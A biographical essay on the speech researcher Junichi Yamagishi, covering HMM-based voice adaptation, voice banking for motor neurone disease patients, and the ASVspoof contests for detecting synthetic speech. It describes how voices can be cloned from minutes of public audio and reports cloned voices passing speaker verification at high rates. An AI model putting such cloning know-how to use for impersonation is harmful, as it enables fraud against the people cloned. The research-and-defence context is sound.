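# Junichi Yamagishi: a career in speech synthesis and the detection of fake voices

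## Tokyo Institute of Technology: adapting a synthetic voice to a new speaker

Junichi Yamagishi is a Japanese speech researcher and a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo. In a July 2025 lecture, *音声生成AI・ボイスクローンの悪用対策* ("Measures against the misuse of speech-generating AI and voice clones"), he divides his career into two halves of about ten years each, the first on speech synthesis and the second on the security and privacy of speech. The first half began with a doctorate at Tokyo Institute of Technology on how to make a machine speak in a particular person's voice from only a few minutes of that person's recorded speech.

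### Synthetic voices and voice checks

Text-to-speech synthesis turns written text into spoken audio. In the early 2000s the most popular method was unit selection, in which a program searches a large database of one person's recordings for suitable fragments, smaller than words, and joins them. At its best it sounded very good, and in 2007 Zen, Nose and colleagues still considered that quality very hard to surpass in *The HMM-based Speech Synthesis System (HTS) Version 2.0*. But the program can only play back what the speaker has recorded. It needs a suitable example of each sound in each context, so a natural-sounding voice took hours of speech from one person. Adding another speaker's voice, or an angry version of the same voice, required more recordings.

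Yamagishi worked with hidden Markov models (HMMs) instead. An HMM is a statistical model of a sequence that passes through unseen states. In his systems, each speech sound has a chain of five states, and each state holds a mean and a variance for every measurement of the sound at that moment. The measurements are 25 numbers for the spectrum, which carries the timbre, one for the pitch, and others for how fast all of these are changing. To speak a sentence, the program strings together the models for its sounds, sets how long to stay in each state, calculates the most probable course of the measurements, and uses the result to control a digital filter. The output contains no recorded speech, and a program can alter the voice by changing the numbers that define it.

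Voice conversion changes a recording so that it sounds as if another person had spoken it. Both voice conversion and speech synthesis can be used for voice cloning, which creates a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person. Both can also undermine speaker verification, which checks by voice whether speakers are who they claim to be. A verification system scores how similar a new recording is to one the real user enrolled earlier, and accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more real users. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two kinds of error are equally frequent. An EER of 5% means that, at this threshold, the system accepts 5% of impostors and rejects 5% of real users.

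Spoofing means presenting synthetic, converted or replayed speech to a verification system to pass as someone else. Yamagishi explains in the 2025 lecture that the closer a clone comes to the real voice, the more the two sets of scores overlap and the higher the verification system's EER climbs. A detector, also called a "countermeasure" in the speech literature, decides whether speech is real or fake. It has its own EER, and a low one is better for the defender. Yamagishi worked on these problems in the second half of his career, whereas during his doctorate the goal was to get close to the target voice.

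### Education and the Kobayashi group

According to the National Institute of Informatics' *PROFILE* (2016), Yamagishi graduated in engineering from Tokyo Institute of Technology in March 2002, then completed his master's degree there in September 2003 and his doctorate in March 2006. He finished both graduate degrees early, taking four years in total instead of the usual five in Japan.

He worked with Takao Kobayashi, a professor who had taken all three of his degrees at the same university and joined its staff in 1982. In the mid-1990s, Kobayashi, Keiichi Tokuda and others had devised the algorithm that generates speech measurements from HMMs. From 2003 to 2005, Kobayashi held a government grant for the research that Yamagishi's thesis was part of. The final summary in KAKEN, Japan's public grant database, *Realization of average-voice-based speech synthesis with diverse voices and speaking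 styles* (2005), lists two goals, producing speech in any given person's voice and in varied styles and emotions, and Yamagishi published on both.

His thesis, *Average-voice-based speech synthesis*, won the Tejima prize for doctoral dissertations. The National Institute of Informatics dates the award to October 2006. Yamagishi's profile on researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers, dates it to 2007 and describes it as the prize for the university's best PhD thesis.

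The same profile is a little generous in saying that the thesis "pioneered speaker-adaptive speech synthesis". In *Analysis of Speaker Adaptation Algorithms for HMM-Based Speech Synthesis*, Yamagishi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2009) themselves trace the approach to a 1997 paper from the Kobayashi group, five years before Yamagishi had his first degree. By 2001 another student, Masatsune Tamura, had adapted both timbre and pitch. So Yamagishi inherited an idea that already worked to some extent. He mostly contributed a much better starting model and extended the adaptation to rhythm.

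### From an average voice to a particular one

Adaptation starts from the average voice model, a synthesis model trained on several speakers. Before adaptation, the model generates speech with the averaged timbre and intonation of those speakers.

Building a good average voice takes more than pooling everyone's recordings. The model distinguishes each sound by its neighbours, its accent, its place in the phrase and much else, and there are far more combinations than any recordings could cover. The program sorts the combinations with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about context, and those that reach the same leaf share one mean and one variance. When the speakers have read different sentences, some leaves contain only one person's speech. In *A Context Clustering Technique for Average Voice Models*, Yamagishi, Tamura and colleagues (2003) measured this with six speakers who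 had each read a different set of 50 sentences. Half of the pitch leaves lacked at least one speaker, and 19% held only one. In one test sentence the average voice began unnaturally high because the leaves for its opening contained only one woman's data.

They addressed this with a tree shared by all the speakers. The program may use a question only if it divides every speaker's data, so each leaf holds speech from every speaker. The leaf's mean is then the average of the speakers' means, weighted by how much speech each contributed to the leaf. Yamagishi, Tamura and colleagues (2002) had already presented this tree at a conference in the year Yamagishi received his first degree.

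A balanced leaf still mixes deep voices with high ones. The next step, speaker adaptive training, comes from speech recognition and handles these differences during training. It treats each training speaker as a linear transform of one common model, and it estimates the transforms and the common model together. The transforms capture what differences they can, leaving the common model with what the speakers share. Yamagishi, Tamura and colleagues combined this training with the shared tree in *A Training Method of Average Voice Model for HMM-Based Speech Synthesis* (2003).

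Then comes speaker adaptation proper. A new person records some sentences, and the program looks for the transform of the average voice that makes those recordings most probable:

new mean = A × old mean + b

Here the old mean is the list of average measurements in a state, A is a matrix and b is a list of offsets. The method is called maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR), and it also comes from speech recognition. Many states share the same A and b, so the method needs only a little speech from the new speaker.

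A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that three states of the average voice have mean pitches of 120, 150 and 180 Hz, and the new speaker's recordings cover only the first two, at 170 and 215 Hz. Solving 170 = 120A + b and 215 = 150A + b gives A = 1.5 and b = −10. For the third state the model predicts 1.5 × 180 − 10 = 260 Hz, although the speaker never recorded that sound. The real system works on the logarithm of pitch and on dozens of measurements at once. It fits the transform to all the recorded speech using probability, rather than solving for two points. With enough data, it uses separate transforms for different branches of the tree.

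An adapted voice also takes little storage. Everyone can share the average voice, so only a set of transforms has to be stored for each person. Yamagishi et al. (2010) make this point in *Thousands of Voices for HMM-Based Speech Synthesis*, part of Yamagishi's later work on large-scale cloning in Edinburgh.

Adapting rhythm required a different model. People differ in how long they hold their sounds, but an ordinary HMM has no explicit description of duration. It has only a fixed probability of staying in a state for another five-millisecond step. A stay of one step is therefore the most likely, and each additional step makes a stay less likely. This describes vowels poorly and provides no average duration for a transform to shift. Earlier versions of the group's system worked out durations separately, after the rest of the training. *Average-Voice-Based Speech Synthesis Using HSMM-Based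 Speaker Adaptation and Adaptive Training* (Yamagishi and Kobayashi, 2007) used the hidden semi-Markov model, in which every state has its own distribution of durations. The formula for adapting the other means then works for the mean duration too. If the average voice stays in a state for 40 milliseconds and the fit gives a factor of 1.2 and an offset of 5 milliseconds (invented numbers again), the new voice stays for 53. Yamagishi and Kobayashi could now adapt timbre, pitch and duration together, and they extended the adaptive training to include durations.

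### The listening tests

In the first of the 2003 papers, Yamagishi and colleagues tested the average voice before any adaptation. They played eleven men pairs of sentences, one made with the old kind of tree and one with the shared tree, and asked which sounded more natural. The shared tree got most of the votes at every amount of training data, from 50 to 300 sentences per speaker. Its lead was largest when data were scarce, with more than 80% of the votes when each speaker had a different set of fewer than 150 sentences. In another test, five men marked which of 53 sentences were clearly unnatural. They marked an average of 21.0 for the old tree and 7.0 for the shared tree. Shifting all the training speakers to a common mean pitch beforehand reduced these figures to 14.2 and 1.3.

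To a panel of seven listeners, a shared-tree voice built from 50 sentences per speaker sounded almost as natural as an old-style voice built from 450. This was the most useful result for anyone paying for recordings. The panels were small, but the differences were large. In the second paper that year, Yamagishi and colleagues examined whether a better average voice also makes a better copy of a particular person. They found that their adapted voices came closer to the target speaker than those of the earlier method.

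The 2009 comparison is much more thorough. Yamagishi was in Edinburgh by the time it appeared, but his four co-authors were from Tokyo Institute of Technology. The team trained average voices on four men and four women, with 450 sentences from each, and adapted them to four other speakers. Starting from one individual's voice was risky because the result depended heavily on whose voice it was. An average of speakers of the target's sex was a better starting point than an average of both sexes.

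Yamagishi and colleagues also proposed a new adaptation algorithm called CSMAPLR (constrained structural maximum a posteriori linear regression). It changes plain MLLR in two ways. First, it transforms the variances along with the means. A speaker with lively intonation has a wider pitch range than the average voice, and moving the means alone does not reliably reproduce it. In the invented example above, A = 1.5 would also widen a spread of 10 Hz to 15 Hz. Second, it estimates one transform from all of the new speaker's data and uses that as a prior for the finer transforms further down the tree, which keeps the transform for a branch with little data close to the overall one. With 50 sentences from each of three male speakers, seven listeners judged the CSMAPLR voices significantly closer to the target than the MLLR voices, a result that neither change achieved alone.

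The researchers compared adapted voices with voices trained from scratch on the same recordings of the target speaker, using between 50 and 450 sentences. Adaptation did better with 50 sentences, as expected, but they were puzzled that it also did better with 450, when the target's own speech might have seemed sufficient. They suspected that the decision trees explained this, because an average voice is trained on thousands of sentences and so has a larger tree, especially for pitch. To check, they varied the training data for the average voice from 450 to 4,050 sentences and adapted each version to six speakers. Above 1,350 sentences, listeners rated the adapted voices more natural than the from-scratch voices for all six speakers, and the acoustic measurements were still improving at 4,050. Adding training data helped more than any of the refinements they had been studying, which they call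 "ironic".

They estimate that the new speaker has to record about 100 utterances, or six minutes of speech, for the synthetic voice to sound natural.

That figure comes from tests that compared HMM voices only with other HMM voices, not with unit selection at its best. The recordings were clean Japanese studio speech. In the test of starting models, the reference sample had been through the same speech-generating filter, so listeners judged how close the voices came to the filter's best output, a lower standard than natural speech. The filter's input was a simple pulse or noise signal, a crude approximation of the human voice source.

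A linear transform of the average voice does not capture everything about a speaker. Listeners could hear the difference when the researchers added a step that pulls each state towards the target speaker's own data, though the gain in rated similarity was modest, and significant only with 100 or 200 sentences. The researchers still tuned the number of transforms by hand, and they left adaptation without a transcript of the new speaker's words for future work.

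### HTS

Other laboratories could try much of this with HTS (the "HMM-based speech synthesis system"), an open-source toolkit for building HMM voices. A working group from several universities first released it in December 2002 as a set of modifications to HTK, an existing HMM toolkit. HTK's licence forbids redistribution and commercial use, so from 2003 the group also supplied a small engine that runs finished voices without HTK and that companies could build into their own products.

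Version 2.0 followed in December 2006, with speaker adaptation as one of its two main additions. The group had used its own adaptation code for years but could not release it because it was not portable. A rewrite of the corresponding parts of HTK solved this problem. The release included MLLR, the variant that also transforms variances, and speaker adaptive training, as well as a demonstration script that adapts an English voice. Yamagishi is the third of seven authors of the paper describing the release, after Heiga Zen of Nagoya Institute of Technology and Takashi Nose of Tokyo Institute of Technology. Zen and colleagues credit the software to the whole working group, so Yamagishi's share of the code is hard to determine, though adaptation was the subject of his thesis.

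Version 2.0 could not yet adapt durations. The group planned to add this feature and the hidden semi-Markov model in version 2.1, scheduled for March 2008. By then Yamagishi was on the staff of the University of Edinburgh, where he had first gone as a visiting researcher in 2006.

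## University of Edinburgh: voice cloning and voices for people losing their speech

Yamagishi became a research fellow at Edinburgh's Centre for Speech Technology Research (CSTR) in April 2007. The centre dates from 1984 and brings together staff from linguistics and informatics. His main senior colleagues there were Simon King, an engineer by training who held a post in linguistics, and Steve Renals, a professor at Edinburgh since 2003. King helped to run the Blizzard Challenge, an annual contest in which research teams build synthetic voices from the same recordings and listeners rate the results, and became CSTR's director in 2011.

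In 2011 Yamagishi won a Career Acceleration Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. The fellowship was meant to give him an independent international career within five years. The University of Edinburgh valued it at more than £900,000 in a news item, *EPSRC award to speech expert*, but later gave the figure as £741,000. Both figures may be right, since EPSRC normally pays 80% of a project's full cost, and £741,000 is 80% of about £926,000.

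The lower figure comes from one of two case studies that the university wrote for the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's periodic assessment of university research. The case studies also differ on his job title. *Clinical and commercial applications of text-to-speech synthesis technologies* (2014) lists him as a lecturer from 2013, while *Personalised speech synthesis improves quality of life* (2021) lists him as a senior research fellow, employed until August 2020. For the later part of that time he also had a post at NII in Tokyo. Edinburgh then made him an honorary professor until July 2023, according to NII's *Prof. YAMAGISHI Junichi was appointed as Honorary Professor*.

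### Cloning from imperfect recordings

The Tokyo experiments had relied on clean studio speech. Yamagishi, Nose, King, Renals and colleagues from Japan and China went further in *Robust Speaker-Adaptive HMM-Based Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2009). Their system, HTS-2007, kept the average voice and the CSMAPLR adaptation and improved much of the rest of the system.

Earlier HMM voices buzzed, because the filter ran on either pulses or noise. HTS-2007 mixed the two in five frequency bands, in proportions measured from real speech. The older voices also sounded muffled. The most probable course for a measurement is a smooth one that stays near the average, whereas a real voice moves around more. Two of the co-authors, Tomoki Toda and Keiichi Tokuda, had devised a remedy, in which the program looks for the course c that maximises

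ω × log P(c | model) + log P(variance of c | target speaker)

The first term is high when the course is probable. The second term falls when the course varies either more or less over the sentence than the target speaker's speech does, and ω sets the balance between the two terms. In preliminary tests, this change improved the quality more than any other.

The team also found a better way to use recordings from both sexes. A database may not have enough speakers of the target speaker's sex for a good average voice, so HTS-2007 added the speaker's sex as a question in the decision trees. The resulting trees tended to separate vowels by sex but not consonants, so the system could combine men's and women's data for consonants.

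In one test, 25 listeners compared two synthetic voices of the same man. HTS-2007 had adapted one using 100 sentences of his speech, and an earlier system had built the other from 1,000. The listeners heard no clear difference, but they slightly preferred HTS-2007 when it also had the 1,000 sentences.

HTS-2007 did less well in the 2007 Blizzard Challenge, where each team had up to eight hours of one man's speech. Listeners found it less natural and less like the speaker than Festival, Edinburgh's unit-selection system, though it did well on intelligibility. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed part of this gap to the test sentences, which came from the same genres as the recordings, so Festival could often play back longer stretches intact. On sentences unlike the recordings, 33 listeners rated an HTS-2007 voice made from six minutes of speech more natural than a Festival voice made from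 an hour. A successor trained on 41 hours of speech tied for the most natural English voice in part of the 2008 challenge.

For the experiment that gave the paper its title, the team collected audio of a well-known American politician from the web, with some background noise and changing microphones. They built voices from one hour and from four hours of this audio, using HTS-2007, Festival, an HMM system trained only on the target speaker, and a hybrid that uses HMMs to choose recorded fragments. Listeners then rated how naturally each voice read "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". Festival did very badly because each fragment kept the sound of its own recording session, which made the speech patchy. The hybrid had a milder form of the same problem. The poor recordings affected HTS-2007 least, and it was the only system that improved with four hours of audio instead of one.

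The team suggested two reasons. The decision trees came from other people's clean speech, so the noise could not damage them. The adaptation transforms can also compensate for some differences in recording conditions. For example, a microphone that dulls the high frequencies shifts the spectral measurements by a roughly constant amount, which the offset b in the adaptation formula can represent.

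The test covered one speaker and only a little noise, but it showed that a voice could be cloned without the speaker's help, from material already in public. The uses Yamagishi and colleagues had in mind were dubbing, speech translation, "virtual celebrity actors" and replacement voices for patients.

### Fifteen hundred voices

If adaptation could work with imperfect recordings, researchers could use existing ones instead of hiring speakers. Speech-recognition researchers had already recorded hundreds of people reading aloud. Each person had usually read fewer than 100 sentences, while a voice built from scratch normally needed more than 500. But the speakers had mostly read different sentences, so together they covered far more combinations of sounds than a typical synthesis database, in which everyone reads the same script.

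In the "Thousands of Voices" paper, Yamagishi et al. built more than 1,500 synthetic voices from speech databases in English, Spanish, Finnish, Mandarin and Japanese, which they believed was the largest such collection in existence. Programs produced phonetic labels from the transcripts, trained average voices on each database and adapted these to the individual speakers in it. The team put the voices on an online map, where visitors could click a marker to hear a speaker and, for English and some Spanish voices, type in their own text.

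The databases worked best as training material for the average voice. The researchers took one British man's studio recordings and adapted several average voices to them. A panel of 68 listeners found the result from an average voice trained on 81 hours of *Wall Street Journal* readings about as natural as the result from one trained on CSTR's own 41 hours of studio speech, although none of the newspaper readers were British. An average voice trained on only five hours of speech did significantly worse. Adding noisy recordings from cars and public places to a Mandarin average voice made no significant difference.

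Cloning the people in the databases was harder. For one male speaker, adaptation worked better than training from scratch with only six minutes of speech. The two methods were level at about an hour, and with two hours the from-scratch voice sounded more natural. A voice made with 15 minutes of this speaker's data had a median naturalness score of only 2.5 out of 5, which the researchers blame on noisy recordings. The earlier estimate that six minutes is enough therefore holds for studio speech, but not for arbitrary recordings.

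A comparison of 120 of the English voices found that they grouped by where the speakers had been recorded. The differences between sites were larger than those between people, because the system had cloned the acoustics of the recording room along with each speaker's voice.

The researchers also asked 40 listeners to rate 59 adapted male voices and the average voice. The average voice scored highest, at 3.9 out of 5, and ratings tended to fall as voices moved further from it. Yamagishi et al. compare this with a finding in psychology that people prefer averaged faces. The ratings may also mean that people with unusual voices get worse copies.

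The paper ends with a list of uses for so many voices, including giving patients a choice of starting voices close to their own and testing speaker verification against cloned speech.

### The VCTK corpus

CSTR also recorded its own database for this kind of work. Yamagishi (2012) released the *CSTR VCTK Corpus*, named after the centre's Voice Cloning Toolkit, in August 2012. It had 109 English speakers with various accents, each reading about 400 sentences. Most of the text came from the Glasgow newspaper *The Herald*, with a different selection for each speaker. Everyone also read the same two passages, one designed to bring out accents. Yamagishi (2019) released the current version, which has 110 speakers.

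Yamagishi, Veaux and MacDonald write that the *CSTR VCTK Corpus* was made for building average voices and adapting them to new speakers. The corpus remained in use longer than that method. Google DeepMind used it in its 2016 work on WaveNet, a neural network that generates sound waves directly, without HMMs.

The corpus probably grew out of CSTR's medical work. By January 2012 the centre had recorded about a hundred healthy people from around the UK as "voice donors" for patients, using its semi-anechoic chamber. It planned to make the recordings available to researchers.

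### Repairing a damaged voice

Motor neurone disease (MND) kills the nerve cells that control the muscles, and about three quarters of patients cannot speak by the time they die. Many use a communication aid that reads typed text aloud. In *Speech synthesis technologies for individuals with vocal disabilities* (2012), Yamagishi, Veaux and colleagues complain that these devices had few voices, almost always with the wrong accent and sometimes of the wrong sex. Existing services needed a lot of clear speech to build a personal voice, and some patients sought help only once their speech was failing.

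Euan MacDonald, who had MND, founded a research centre for the disease at the university with his father in 2007. In 2010, as his speech worsened, he asked researchers there whether a communication aid could sound like him, partly for the sake of his two young sons. According to *Voice activated*, the university's alumni profile of the speech therapist Phillipa Rewaj, the request reached the speech researchers by chance. Thomas Bak, a neuroscientist who supervised Rewaj's doctorate, mentioned it on a hillwalking trip to someone from the School of Informatics, where Yamagishi worked.

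CSTR had only three minutes of MacDonald's speech, all of it already disordered. Ordinary adaptation would have copied the symptoms along with the voice. But an HMM voice stores timbre, pitch, breathiness and duration separately, so the researchers could keep the parts that still sounded like MacDonald and replace the rest with parts from a healthy voice. The healthy voice could come from a single donor or be an average of several people's voices. Yamagishi and colleagues compare the procedure to a transplant.

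An unnamed Edinburgh patient had had motor neurone disease for three years when researchers made a synthetic voice for him. They adapted the voice using five minutes of an informal interview recorded in a quiet office, then replaced parts of it with parts from his brother's voice. The family was very positive.

Speech disorders differ, but each tends to produce consistent errors, so the researchers could decide on many of the replacements in advance. Creer, Cunningham and colleagues (2013), a team from Sheffield with Yamagishi as the fourth author, set out the options in *Building personalised synthetic voices for individuals with severe speech impairment*:

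| Problem in the patient's speech | Repair |
|---|---|
| Slurred or unintelligible stretches | Leave them out of the adaptation data |
| Sounds held for erratic lengths | Use the average voice's durations |
| Flat pitch | Keep the patient's pitch but widen its range |
| Breathy or hoarse quality | Use the average voice's noise component |
| Loudness that fades or jumps | Use the average voice's energy |
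| Vocal folds vibrating at the wrong moments | Use the average voice's pattern of voicing |

They tried this on three men, one with the after-effects of a stroke, one with Parkinson's disease and one with a progressive loss of speech. Two of the men and five speech therapists who knew the speakers judged the results. Creer and colleagues concluded that they had captured many personal characteristics, such as age and regional identity, for one of the three. The man with Parkinson's did not recognise himself. That may be weak evidence of a poor likeness, because he also gave the lowest possible score to a demonstration voice, made from healthy speech, that the therapists had rated 4 or more out of 5. The average voice also made the task harder, because five of the six people behind it were North American and all three patients were British.

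MacDonald's case went better. He used his rebuilt voice every day, through a device that he controlled with his eyes.

### From ten patients to a national service

The project, first known as the Voicebank Research Project and later as Speak:Unique, began in 2011. Yamagishi and colleagues hoped each year to recruit 50 patients, about half of Scotland's new MND cases, and 150 donors. In an extended trial, CSTR gave ten patients rebuilt voices that they used through an internet-connected device such as an iPad. Several hundred people across Scotland, including the First Minister, gave recordings. The project used these to build average voices for particular accents. The recordings were also insurance for the donors, who might one day need a synthetic voice themselves.

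Rewaj led the clinical side from 2013. In 2016 the Scottish Government funded a £200,000 trial to find out whether ordinary health service staff could run the whole process, from the first consultation to the delivery of a voice. The trial provided voices for 168 people with MND, about 42% of those living with the disease in Scotland in any given year. The University of Edinburgh's 2021 case study relies on patients' own accounts of the benefit, including one from a patient whose grandchildren thought the voice sounded "just like Gramps". These accounts do not measure how much more patients benefit from a personal voice than from an ordinary synthetic one.

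By the end of the project the team had recorded 1,644 donors, according to the Euan MacDonald Centre's *SpeakUnique voicebank research*. Users of the finished service record about 40 minutes of speech, which they can do at home. That is more than MacDonald's three minutes but less than the six hours or more that older methods needed. For people with no intelligible speech left, the service designs a voice to match their age, sex and accent.

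The university formed SpeakUnique Ltd in 2019, and the company launched its first products in June 2020. By the end of that year it had eight employees and more than £510,000 of investment.

The change in Scottish law came through Gordon Aikman, a campaigner with MND and one of the project's early participants. He lobbied for patients to have communication aids and voice banking, and the Scottish Parliament included a duty to provide communication equipment in the Health (Tobacco, Nicotine etc. and Care) (Scotland) Act 2016. The duty covers anyone who has difficulty speaking, whatever the cause. The university presents the amendment as a result of its research, but the campaign was Aikman's, and the duty concerns equipment in general rather than personal voices. A minister did thank Aikman in January 2016 for bringing the project to the government's attention.

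### Who did what

The University of Edinburgh has credited different people for this work in different documents. In its 2021 case study, it writes of "King and colleagues" and "King's research", and names Yamagishi as King's most notable collaborator. The case study was the university's entry in modern languages and linguistics, and such an entry has to connect benefits outside academia to research by the department's own staff, where King was the professor. King is an author of all six papers cited as the underlying research. Yamagishi is an author of four, and the first author of the three on robust adaptation, the thousands of voices and voice repair.

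In its 2014 case study, the entry in computer science, the University of Edinburgh mostly writes "we" and lists six researchers in alphabetical order, with Yamagishi last. The alumni page, written to introduce Rewaj to other graduates, has one sentence on Yamagishi, which says he "pioneered a new method of speech synthesis using donor voices".

That sentence is fair if "pioneered" can include work shared with others. Yamagishi brought the adaptation method from Tokyo and led the papers that made it robust. But Creer's group in Sheffield had already published work on voices for people with speech disorders in January 2010, with Yamagishi as a co-author, and the early trials of voice repair were a joint effort. According to the university's record of the conference paper *Voice Banking and Voice Reconstruction for MND patients* (2011), Renals led Natural Speech Technology, a £6.2 million programme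 that helped pay for the research, with King as co-investigator.

MacDonald had the idea of applying the method to MND. Rewaj and other clinicians worked with the patients, helped refine the voices and assessed their effect on quality of life. Edinburgh Innovations, the university's commercial arm, says Alice Smith led the research project that became SpeakUnique, and does not mention Yamagishi. None of the university's accounts describes him as helping to run the 168-patient trial or the company.

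## ASVspoof: testing whether synthetic speech can be detected

While Yamagishi was building voices in Edinburgh, he was also helping to test whether such voices could fool speaker verification systems. His doctoral supervisor, Kobayashi, had tried this first. In *Evaluation of the Vulnerability of Speaker Verification to Synthetic Speech* (2010), De Leon, Pucher and Yamagishi recount that Kobayashi and three colleagues synthesised the voices of 20 people in 1999 and tested them on a system that had accepted no human impostors. The system accepted more than 70% of the synthetic voices. The following year the group made it compare pitch as well, which reduced the figure to 32%, but it then accepted 1.8% of human impostors.

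### Attacks with cloned voices

By 2010 both technologies had improved a great deal. Phillip De Leon, an engineer at New Mexico State University, and Michael Pucher, of a telecommunications research centre in Vienna, returned to the problem with Yamagishi, using the adaptive synthesis system from his Edinburgh work.

In the first experiment, reported in *Revisiting the Security of Speaker Verification Systems Against Imposture Using Synthetic Speech* (2010), De Leon, Apsingekar and colleagues cloned the voices of nine Austrian speakers from 19, 38 or 76 seconds of clean speech. They tested the clones on two verification systems that made no mistakes with human speech. Both systems accepted every clone presented as the person it was copied from, even when it was made from only 19 seconds of speech. They rejected clones presented as anyone else, so they were not accepting all synthetic speech.

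Nine speakers is a small sample, but in the second experiment De Leon and colleagues used 283 of the *Wall Street Journal* readers whose recordings had also gone into the "Thousands of Voices" collection. The verification system had an EER of 0.4% on human speech, but it accepted 254 of the 283 clones, or 90%.

In *Evaluation of Speaker Verification Security and Detection of HMM-based Synthetic Speech*, De Leon, Pucher and colleagues (2012) then compared two systems on the same speakers. One had an EER of 0.284% on human speech and accepted 85.5% of the clones. The other had an EER of 0.002% but still accepted 81.3%, so being far better at telling people apart gave it very little protection. Moving the threshold would not have helped, because the clones' scores overlapped with those of the real users. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the recordings were clean, some targets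 had supplied up to 27 minutes of speech, and the average voice came from the same people the researchers later cloned.

The 2012 team also built a detector that measured phase, the relative timing of the waves that make up a sound. People barely hear phase, so synthesisers usually simplify it. Trained on output from the same synthesiser, the detector classified every test sample correctly, but this training required building a synthetic voice for each customer of the verification system. As a shortcut, the team ran real speech through the synthesiser's vocoder, the component that turns speech into measurements and back into sound, and trained the detector on the result. With the threshold set at the EER, this version cut the acceptance of clones to 2.5% but rejected about 3% of real users.

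The researchers then trained the detector with a different vocoder from the one used to make the clones. The detector had caught 90.1% of the synthetic speech at its original threshold, but it caught 50% after training with one substitute vocoder and 6.3% after training with another. Detectors have been less reliable against unfamiliar synthesis methods ever since.

In the 2025 lecture, Yamagishi says he realised in 2011–2013 that voice clones could be used for attacks, but two of these papers appeared in 2010. The discrepancy may arise because the lecture lists his work under the post he held at the time, or he may mean when he began to take the danger seriously.

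### The organisers

These experiments were limited because the same people made the attacks and the detector. Other groups did the same with their own data, so nobody could compare the results. Interspeech, a large annual speech conference, held a special session on spoofing in 2013.

Nicholas Evans and Tomi Kinnunen became Yamagishi's main partners in building a common test. Evans works on speech and biometric security at EURECOM, a graduate school and research centre in France. Kinnunen specialises in speaker recognition at the University of Eastern Finland. They added expertise in the systems under attack to Yamagishi's knowledge of how to make the attacks. Evans and Kinnunen wrote a text on speaker verification with colleagues including Yamagishi, De Leon and Zhizheng Wu, who was then at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Wu was also the first author of a 2015 survey of spoofing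 and countermeasures, written with Evans, Kinnunen, Yamagishi and two others.

The test became a series of contests called ASVspoof (ASV stands for automatic speaker verification). The papers introducing the five rounds each have a different first author: Wu, Kinnunen, Massimiliano Todisco of EURECOM, Yamagishi, and Xin Wang of NII. Yamagishi is one of four people who co-wrote all five papers, along with Evans, Kinnunen and Md Sahidullah.

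### How a round works

Yamagishi outlines the procedure in the slides of a 2021 keynote, *Automatic detection of generated voices and faces*. The organisers publish a set of real and fake recordings with labels, and teams use it to train detectors. They then publish test recordings without labels. Many of the fakes in the test come from methods absent from the training set, because a real attacker would not tell the defender which method to expect. Each team scores every recording with its detector and submits the scores. The organisers use the withheld labels to calculate every team's errors in the same way and rank the teams.

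The simplest measure is the detector's equal error rate (EER). Suppose a test contains 1,000 real recordings and 1,000 fakes. At a low threshold, the detector rejects 10 of the real recordings and accepts 150 fakes. At a higher threshold, it rejects 60 real recordings and accepts 60 fakes. Both error rates are now 6%, so the EER is 6%.

A bank would care more about how the detector and the verification system perform together. Kinnunen, Yamagishi and others devised the tandem detection cost function for this purpose:

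tandem cost = sum over error types of (cost × prior × probability of error)

The prior is how often a given kind of speaker turns up. There are four types of error: the detector rejects a real user, the verification system rejects a real user, a human impostor gets past both, or a synthetic voice gets past both.

In the settings for the latest round, 94.05% of attempts come from real users, 0.95% from human impostors and 5% from synthetic voices, and a false acceptance counts ten times as much as a false rejection. In an invented example, the detector rejects 2% of real users, the verification system rejects another 3%, and 1% of human impostors and 10% of synthetic voices get through. The four terms are then 0.019, 0.028, 0.001 and 0.050, which add up to 0.098. Synthetic voices account for half the total although they make only 5% of the attempts. A fake that sounds nothing like the target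 adds little to the total, even if it easily passes the detector, because the verification system will reject it.

### From known attacks to neural voices

The first round, in 2015, had ten attacks, seven using voice conversion and three using speech synthesis. Entrants could train on five and were tested on all ten. According to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019), one attack used HTS with speaker adaptation from only 20 utterances, a technique from Yamagishi's earlier speciality.

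In 2017 the organisers switched to replay attacks, in which someone plays back a recording of the victim. This needs no knowledge of speech synthesis. Contributors made the replays with many combinations of microphone, loudspeaker and surroundings. The training set had three types of replay and the test set had 57.

The 2019 round covered synthetic, converted and replayed speech. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks that used neural networks and replaced the EER with the tandem cost as the main measure. The contest drew 63 teams, and more than half beat both of the organisers' baseline detectors. Google, the Japanese telecoms company NTT, the Chinese speech company iFlytek and others helped produce 19 kinds of synthetic and converted speech. Six were in the training set and 13 in the test set, and only two of those 13 used a method from the training set.

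The fakes were much better than those of 2015. The organisers tested them on a strong verification system trained on thousands of speakers. The system's EER for one attack was about 65%, which means that it tended to score the fakes as more like the target than the target's own speech. That attack may have done so well because it used unit selection, which joins fragments of real speech.

Detectors had improved too. In the 2021 keynote, Yamagishi pointed out that the top teams could detect fakes that human listeners could not. He reasoned that detectors and synthesisers advance together because detectors learn from synthesisers' output, and said that "the equilibrium between spoofing and anti-spoofing technologies seems to continue". He was describing the present, not making a prediction, but the claim was still rather optimistic. According to another slide in the same talk, the accuracy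 of detectors trained on ASVspoof data dropped significantly on other databases.

### Fakes from outside the database

Some of those other databases came from the Voice Conversion Challenge, a contest that began in 2016. Tomoki Toda of Nagoya University, a co-author of Yamagishi's Edinburgh work on robust cloning, was one of its founders, and Yamagishi was another organiser. Teams convert the same recordings into the same target voices, and listeners rate how natural the results sound and how closely they match the target. The contest produces many fakes by teams trying to make good ones. The 2019 ASVspoof data already included fakes made with one of the contest's best methods, and Toda is one of many co-authors on the paper describing that database.

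For the 2021 round, the organisers added converted speech from the 2018 and 2020 challenges, which introduced more than 100 methods absent from the 2019 training data. This speech formed a new deepfake track, compressed in common formats such as MP3 and meant to resemble audio on social media and video sites. Another track used speech that the organisers had sent over real telephone connections between Asia and Europe. The round also had a replay track and contained more than a million recordings in total, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

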